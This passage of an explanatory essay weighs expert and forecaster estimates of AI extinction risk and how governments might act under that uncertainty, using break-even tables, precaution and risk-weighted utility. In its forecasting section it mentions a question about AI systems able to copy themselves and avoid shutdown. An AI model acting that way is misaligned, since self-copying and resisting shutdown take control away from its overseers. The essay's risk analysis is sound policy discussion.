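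The means were higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the version of the question with no time limit. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, put the risk at 10% or more.

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. However, the survey's reliability is still in doubt because many of the answers came from these people,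 who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

Selection does matter in smaller groups. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

The form of the question can matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and AI Impacts doubts that a repeat would find such a large effect.

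### What the forecasters told each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win prizes for persuading others. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The researchers suspect that participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

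In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, so the sceptics' arguments don't explain all of that fall.

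Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might reduce their disagreement, such as whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to that question to close only about 5% of the gap.

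Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then, which is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk. But across all 38 settled questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better scores were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

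Forecasters show little sign of settling on one estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI experts gave 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a similar range, from 2% if AI progress is slow to 10% if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters do now roughly agree about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

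### What the spread means for a decision

The table compares five of these medians with a measure whose break-even risk is 0.3% and another whose break-even risk is 3%.

| Group | Median estimate | Break-even risk of 0.3% | Break-even risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics after the 2023 discussions | 0.12% | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Just worth it | Not worth it |
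| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Worth it | Evenly balanced |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | 5% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Concerned group after the 2023 discussions | 20% | Worth it | Worth it |

(The comparison is rough. The researchers' figure includes permanent disempowerment, and all of the estimates allow for precautions that people expect others to take, so the baseline risks should be somewhat higher.)

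Medians also don't show disagreement within each group. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, which would rule out both measures, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

For many measures the disagreement doesn't matter. Even at the sceptics' 0.12%, a $100 billion American programme of safety research would be worthwhile if it removed a fortieth of the risk. The disagreement does matter for the slowdown backed by threats against Russia. If that slowdown added a 10% chance of nuclear war, it would break even at a risk of 15%, and only the concerned group's median is high enough to justify it. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. That is reasonable for research funding but not for a measure that might start a war.

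Someone torn between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can average them in more than one way. If each group is equally likely to be right, the risk is the ordinary average, about 10%. If both groups are making rough guesses at the same number, it may be better to take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1.7%. A measure with a break-even risk of 3% is well worth taking at 10% but not at 1.7%.

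### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as an astronomer combines physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they don't think anyone's judgement about this deserves special trust.

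A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. On a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. They also suspect that selection biases the estimates upward. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

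The scoring argument is strong against someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, but much weaker against high estimates. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who never gave a probability below 20% would start to look bad after hundreds or a few thousand forecasts. A good record could therefore rule out a general habit of exaggerating that much, but not a mistake about AI in particular.

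Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, anyone who wants to restrict AI therefore has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. Officials can also misread an estimate if they don't share the forecaster's sense of scale. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

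They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put the emphasis on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from unexpected developments. They defended this approach again in May 2026, in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

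### Why doing less is also a bet

In a comment on the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts were unreliable. But he asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk was high. AI Impacts similarly argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing at the benefits and harms, so well-informed guesses are better than unacknowledged ones.

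A policy that helps at every level of risk may still be the wrong choice. Suppose a resilience programme would remove a tenth of AI risk, and its other benefits would make up for its cost. Restrictions on AI development would remove half of the risk but do as much harm as one percentage point of AI risk. For each policy, the table shows the remaining risk plus any harm the policy does.

| Actual baseline risk | Total with resilience alone | Total with restrictions alone |
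|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.11 points | 1.06 points |
| 2.5% | 2.25 points | 2.25 points |
| 20% | 18 points | 11 points |

Resilience is better than doing nothing in every row. But a government that chooses only resilience is assuming that the risk is below 2.5%, even if it never writes down an estimate. If the risk is actually 20%, it does seven points worse than it could have. A government that restricts AI when the risk is actually 0.12% does about one point worse than it could have. On these numbers, restricting AI needlessly is the smaller mistake, but it could be the larger one if the restrictions carried a danger of war.

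In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project gives the example of early 2020, when many people considered a Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for. It thinks they acted as if being very uncertain meant they were sure to be safe. It concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about harms such as the loss of social trust, which nobody can forecast with a precise model either.

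Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that worrying about something is different from restricting people's freedom in order to prevent it. But they overstate how clearly their political principle favours the AI companies. A company that builds dangerous AI also imposes a risk on everyone, based on its own controversial belief that the risk is acceptable.

The two sides disagree less about what to do first. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies, including transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reports and international cooperation, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Most of these policies have a very low break-even risk, so it makes sense that people with very different estimates can agree on them.

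### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, one option is to ignore them and use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose a ban is certain to stop dangerous AI but might cause a war that kills 5 billion people. At worst, the ban leaves 3 billion survivors and building AI leaves none. Maximin therefore favours the ban, even if the AI risk is one in a billion and the war is almost certain.

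A real ban could also fail. If it might cause a war and then collapse, after which someone builds AI that kills everyone, the worst outcome is the same with or without a ban, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Using maximin therefore leads either to far too much confidence in one option or to no recommendation at all.

The precautionary principle, which is less extreme, holds that when an activity might do serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

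The law professor John McGinnis argued against regulation in 2010. He thought competing states would not give up a technology with military uses, and that even within one country it would be very hard to stop people from doing the research. He wanted governments to support the development of friendly AI instead, partly because such AI could help people foresee other disasters. Druzin and colleagues describe the same race between states and companies but draw the opposite conclusion. They think only shared legal rules can solve the problem, because no company or country can safely slow down alone. The race is a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that anyone could enforce one, which McGinnis doubted.

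The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because acting and not acting usually both carry dangers. Refusing to approve a new medicine avoids its side effects but leaves people ill, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids both choices. For catastrophes he suggests a narrower version. Regulators should take special care to avoid the worst outcomes even when they can't say how likely these are, but they should also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

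This principle gives clear guidance on cheap, safe measures. A government doesn't need to know whether the AI risk is 0.4% or 20% before it requires companies to report serious incidents. But the principle is a reason both to prevent an AI catastrophe and to avoid risking a nuclear war, since either could be irreversible. If a government can't do both, it has to compare how likely and how bad each catastrophe is, which again requires probabilities.

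### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Extremely small probabilities cause a different problem. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward in return. However unlikely he is to deliver it, he can always promise a reward so large that multiplying probability by value favors handing over the wallet. The same calculation could favor costly or dangerous measures against a tiny risk of extinction, because so many people might live in the future.

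The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of the AI risk. The second column counts only people now alive and values each life at $10 million, which is high for most of the world. The third column uses 10¹⁷ future lives, the number that Riedener's calculation for standard utilitarianism implies.

| Baseline risk | Value if only people now alive count | Expected future lives saved |
|---|---|---|
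| 1% | $80 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $8 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | $8,000 | 10,000 |

If AI risk is tiny, measures against it are worth almost nothing to people now alive. But if future lives count in full, even a risk of one in a trillion, which nobody could distinguish from zero, would justify large sacrifices.

One proposed solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, and people that age didn't worry about it. By that standard, someone who agrees with LeCun could ignore the risk from AI. None of the groups in the earlier table could, since even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is twelve times the limit. People routinely buy insurance against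 risks smaller than 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the argument from future generations to Pascal's wager. The comparison is fair if someone would give the same advice however small the risk. But they accept that a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications, so in that case they object to the 1% estimate rather than to multiplying it by the number of lives at stake.

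Even with a high baseline, the problem can return if a particular measure is very unlikely to make any difference, as in Thornley's coin-toss example. Ignoring probabilities below some limit also has an awkward consequence, because thousands of people could each dismiss their own tiny effect as zero even when their contributions add up to a full percentage point.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

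Expected value also treats a risky choice as no worse than a safe one with the same average result. Many people disagree, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that lets them give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a choice with two possible outcomes,

*value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)*

Here *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person uses the actual chance. A cautious person might square it, so that a 95% chance counts as about 90%. If extinction is worth 0 and survival 100, a 5% risk of extinction then lowers the value of the future to 90.25, as if the risk were nearly 10%.

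A cautious person who gives small chances of catastrophe about double weight needs only about half as much AI risk to justify a measure whose downside is certain. Suppose a measure removes all of the AI risk but makes the future 3% less valuable. A risk-neutral person should take it if the risk is above 3%, and the cautious person should take it if the risk is above about 1.5%. Caution helps much less in deciding whether to risk a war, because it also roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of war.

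In 2022 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that a cautious utilitarian might have to prefer hastening human extinction to preventing it. If humanity survives, the future will probably be good, but there is some chance that it will contain suffering on an enormous scale, and extinction rules out both.

Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a terrible future is worth −1,000. If humanity survives, there is a 5% chance that the future will be terrible. The expected value of survival is 45, so a neutral person should want humanity to survive. For the cautious person it is

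*−1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 ≈ −7*

which is worse than extinction. An attitude that seemed to call for more protection against extinction has made extinction look preferable.

The result depends on the invented numbers. If the chance of a terrible future fell from 5% to 4%, survival would be worth about 14 to the cautious person and would again be better than extinction. Someone can also accept the theory and still hold that killing everyone is wrong, whatever the result of the calculation. But a cautious person who counts the whole future has a strong reason to care about what kind of world survives. Perhaps such a person should refuse an AI ban that would prevent extinction by setting up a permanent tyranny.
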